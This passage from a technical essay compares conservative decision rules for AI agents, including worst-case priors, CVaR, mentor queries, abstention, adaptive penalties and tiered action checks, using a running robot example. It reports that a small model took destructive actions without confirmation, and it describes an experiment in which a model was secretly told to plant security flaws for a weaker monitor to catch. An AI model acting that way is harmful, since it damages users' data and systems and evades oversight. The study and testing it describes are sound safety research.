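On AXRP, Krakovna said that a separate impact measure could still be useful even if an agent had to learn human preferences anyway. It could make the reward easier to interpret, and it would let the task reward cover what to do while the measure covered what to avoid. She thought the measure could use features the agent had already learned, such as the colour of a vase, and ignore details that people don't care about, such as the position of each molecule. She also thought that test cases for impact measures would help in checking learned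 rewards. But she warned that an impact measure that seemed to work could create a false sense of security and lead developers to leave out better safeguards.

### Planning for the worst prior

Sometimes a designer can't say which prior is right but can give a set of plausible ones. In 1989, the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the conditions under which a decision-maker judges each option by its lowest expected value across such a set.

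Suppose the probability p of sound ground could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Clearing today is worth B + 18p − 8 and waiting for the survey is worth 10p. Both are lowest at p = 0.3, where clearing is worth B − 2.6 and waiting is worth 3. A robot that chooses the option with the better worst case therefore clears only when B exceeds 5.6. If the true probability is 0.5, it waits when it should clear for payments between 4 and 5.6, and loses at most 1.6.

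A pessimistic robot still needs to plan for future evidence. If it ignored the survey, it would see no reason to clear later, so it would value waiting at 0 and clear whenever B exceeded 2.6. At B = 3, it would clear the wood even though it should wait.

Pessimism can make a robot clear the wood sooner. Suppose the robot knows that p is 0.5 but thinks the chance that the survey will arrive is somewhere between 20% and 100%. Waiting is worth 5 with a survey and 1 without, so in the worst case it is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and the pessimistic robot clears whenever B exceeds 0.8. A robot that used the middle of the range, 60%, would clear only when B exceeds 2.4. The worst-case rule makes an agent avoid whatever it is most uncertain about, which here is waiting, whereas a penalty on lost options always favours keeping the wood.

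### Never being the first to cause something

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to a Bayesian agent that doesn't know what could go wrong. At each step, the agent collects possible models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. It can also hand the choice to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

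The agent asks the mentor more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the pessimistic policy. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often.

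The safety result covers any event that has never happened, such as the clearing of a wood. For each such event, the agent's set of models includes an altered copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the true model and the copy make identical predictions, so no evidence can rule the copy out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy in its set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

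Let ε be the share of belief the agent leaves out, w its prior weight on the true model, and c the weight of the copy relative to the true model. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

ε / (c · w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent can leave out no more than one part in two million of its belief to keep this probability below 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that evidence raises the weight on the true model. If w rose to 0.5, the agent could leave out up to one part in 40,000.

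The designer doesn't need to list the dangers, but the agent's hypotheses must include both the true model and the mentor's policy. The general version of the agent is also impossible to compute in practice. The guarantee covers beneficial events that have never happened before as well as harmful ones. A sufficiently pessimistic robot that had never seen anyone clear a wood would leave the first clearing to its mentor however large B was, so for that action its caution works like a ban. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes.

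### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A milder pessimistic rule maximizes the average result over the worst fraction α of possible outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule to an agent that plans over its own future beliefs. They prove that maximizing CVaR is equivalent to maximizing expected reward against an adversary. It can make bad worlds and bad luck more probable, but it can multiply the probability of any complete course of events by at most 1/α.

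With α = 0.8, the adversary can raise the probability of unsound ground from 0.5 to 0.625. The robot then clears when B exceeds 8 × 0.625 = 5. With α = 0.5, the adversary can raise that probability to 1, so the threshold is 8, the same as with a tax of 4.

The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so it does little to correct overconfidence. If the robot puts the chance of unsound ground at 0.1, α = 0.8 raises that chance only to 0.125 and the threshold from 0.8 to 1. If the robot is certain that the ground is sound, the chance of unsound ground stays at zero however much it is multiplied, and the robot clears for any positive payment.

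CVaR also makes an agent avoid risks that have nothing to do with lost options. Rigter and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi that avoids the city centre because that route, though faster on average, is occasionally very slow. Suppose our robot can take a job that gains 3 or loses 2 with equal probability and changes nothing else. With α = 0.5 it refuses, although the job is worth 0.5 on average and an option-preservation penalty would be zero.

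The agent has to plan for every move the adversary could make and every way its own beliefs could change. Rigter's team approximates this with a tree search and reports that this method clearly outperformed the alternatives in two test domains.

### Asking a mentor

Most learning guarantees limit an agent's average loss, which is not enough when one mistake can be final. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has a low average loss, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is less than one in 10,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its overall chance. It defines regret as the gap between a mentor's overall chance and the agent's.

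Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Their second result gives conditions under which an agent's regret and its rate of asking both fall towards zero as the number of steps grows.

One condition is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor clears a plot with a 5° slope, clearing one with a 6° slope must be almost as safe. The agent doesn't need to know exactly how fast safety falls as situations become less similar. The other condition is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might clear every plot whose slope is below a fixed limit. An agent can learn that rule if the slopes are somewhat random, but it may fail if an adversary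 can choose each slope exactly, because the adversary can keep choosing slopes near the limit.

Plaut and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian methods, which need a prior that includes the true model or one close to it, and a way to compute the posterior. Their agent avoids both requirements, but it needs to know the class of policies the mentor might follow. If that class leaves out the mentor's actual policy, the guarantee no longer holds. The agent also learns to be only about as safe as the mentor, who may not be very good.

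### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Companies may run too many agents to give each one a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only follow an existing policy or abstain. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for following the policy is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent sees a description of each situation before it chooses. Its regret is how much less total reward it gets than if it had always chosen correctly.

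The model has three main assumptions:

- The policy has a positive reward in one familiar reference situation.
- Reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less like that one, so there are no sudden cliffs.
- Situations arrive independently from the same fixed distribution.

An agent that always follows the policy at the first step, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent, however cautious, can make its average regret approach zero, because it can't find out where the policy works without risking a catastrophe.

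Liaw and Plaut's algorithm follows the policy only inside a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops following it wherever the evidence shows it is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it. Under the three assumptions, expected regret per round falls towards zero. However, the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten features, so the result is most useful when there are few features.

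In this model, the agent learns nothing by abstaining, whereas the robot with the wood gets its survey by waiting. Abstaining must also be safe, which it isn't for a robot holding a heavy box.

### Setting the penalty from observed errors

Designers could keep the penalty but let experience set its weight. Overman and Bayati replace AUP's fixed λ with a rule that changes it after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η · (loss − α)

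The loss is 1 if the action broke the designer's standard and 0 if it didn't, though values in between are possible. α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one violation.

They prove that after t + 1 actions the average loss is at most

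α + [(λ_max − λ₀) / η + 1] / (t + 1)

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ_max is a weight at which the agent always chooses its safe default. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ_max is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the bound after 300 actions is about 8.7% for a target of 5%, and it approaches 5% over time.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. For the patch with the most work behind it, the model had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. A weaker model scored each patch in ten calls, each containing only the patch and four random files from the project. The penalty measured how far a patch's scores differed from those of the quickest patch, which served as the default and never came with such an instruction.

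| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule stayed at or below the target in these cases, but with a target of 5%, the share of problems solved was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with the quickest patch. About half of the most thorough patches were flawed, and a perfect reviewer would have rejected only those. The weaker models apparently had trouble telling a flawed patch from one that was merely different.

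The loss of reward was smaller in a text-based adventure game. A target of 15% lowered the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, with about the same reward as with no penalty. A target of 5% lowered the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

The method requires observable violations and a default action that never causes one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The rule raises λ only after a violation, which is too late if the first violation is irreparable.

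### Matching the check to the action

An agent that uses software tools can often check an action instead of avoiding it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that sets how much scrutiny each action gets. The layer calculates an action's risk by multiplying the estimated chance that the action is wrong by the harm it would do if it were. An action with a 20% chance of error has a risk of 0.01 if the harm would be 0.05, and 0.18 if the harm would be 0.9.

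The layer then picks the check with the lowest total of remaining risk, computation and interruption to people. The available checks depend on whether the action can be undone. The agent can first try a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. It can't test an irreversible action this way, so it asks a person to approve the action if the potential harm is high enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 runs of 120,000 actions each. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. All the rules below except the first use the same amount of computing. Each sequence has 20 actions, and it counts as serious harm if at least one of them fails with a consequence of 0.45 or more.

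| How the agent allocates checks | Sequences with serious harm | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0% |
| By chance of error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By chance of error × harm | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% |

CASEL caused slightly more serious harm than the simpler rule that ranks actions by risk, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals. The last row is meant to show the value of taking reversibility into account, but the version it tests also lacks sandboxes and human approval. In the simulation, sandboxes leave 15% of errors and human approval leaves 4%, compared with 42% for verification, so removing those two checks was bound to increase harm. Zhang's team says it assumed these figures and did not measure them.

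A working agent also has to know which of its tools have irreversible effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect. The "destructive" label covers deleting data, spending money and sending email, which is included because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. The agent has to propose any such action and wait for the user to confirm it. In the main test, an untrained small model deleted data or sent messages without confirmation 94 times.

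Training on correct examples raised that model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar types of task, but it learned only partly to ask first when using tools it hadn't seen. Models that had never been shown the labels seemed to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

Checks of this kind still let the agent take a necessary irreversible action once someone approves it, whereas a penalty large enough to stop the agent will stop it even when the action is right. Checks take time, though, and they only help if the person or program doing the checking can spot the problem.

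### Which of these would double-count?

A better prior doesn't double-count anything, because a Bayesian agent already uses its prior to calculate the expected value it maximizes. Most of the other methods add caution whether or not the agent needs it. To compare how much value each method loses, suppose again that half of all plots are sound and that B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. One robot has the right odds, and the other is 90% sure that the ground is sound. Both correctly account for the survey when they plan.

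| Added rule | Average loss per plot, right odds | Average loss per plot, 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.51 |
| Fixed tax of 4 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Worst case for p from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CVaR with α = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Approval at a cost of 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Adjustable tax, target of 5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Adjustable tax, target of 30% | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule gives the same result for both robots because the designer supplied the range. If the second robot had built a range around its own belief, from 0.8 to 1, it would have cleared whenever B exceeded 1.6, and it would have lost 0.29.

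The person giving approval here knows the right odds but nothing about the particular plot, so they can't improve the first robot's decisions and the cost of asking is wasted. A Bayes-adaptive agent already asks whenever it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs, and a rule that makes it ask every time overrides that calculation. If the person had already seen the survey, the first robot would earn 8 on average instead of 7 at B = 6, so asking would be worthwhile at any cost below 1.

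The figures for the adjustable tax apply once it has settled, and they count every plot cleared today on unsound ground as a violation. The robot with the right odds should clear 60% of plots, and half of those will be unsound, so correct decisions lead to violations on 30% of all plots. With a target of 5%, the tax rises until the robot clears only when B exceeds 9. With a target of 30%, the tax settles at 0 for the first robot and 3.2 for the second. It therefore corrects each robot's own error, which no fixed tax can do. But to find the 30% target, the designer must work out how often a correct agent should take the risk, and the robot ruins some plots before the tax reaches the right level.

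Combining methods can also double-count. If a designer adds a tax of 4 to a robot that already plans for the worst case between 0.3 and 0.9, the robot clears a plot only when B exceeds 9.6. If half the plots are sound, it then loses an average of 1.57 per plot, about twice as much as with the tax alone.
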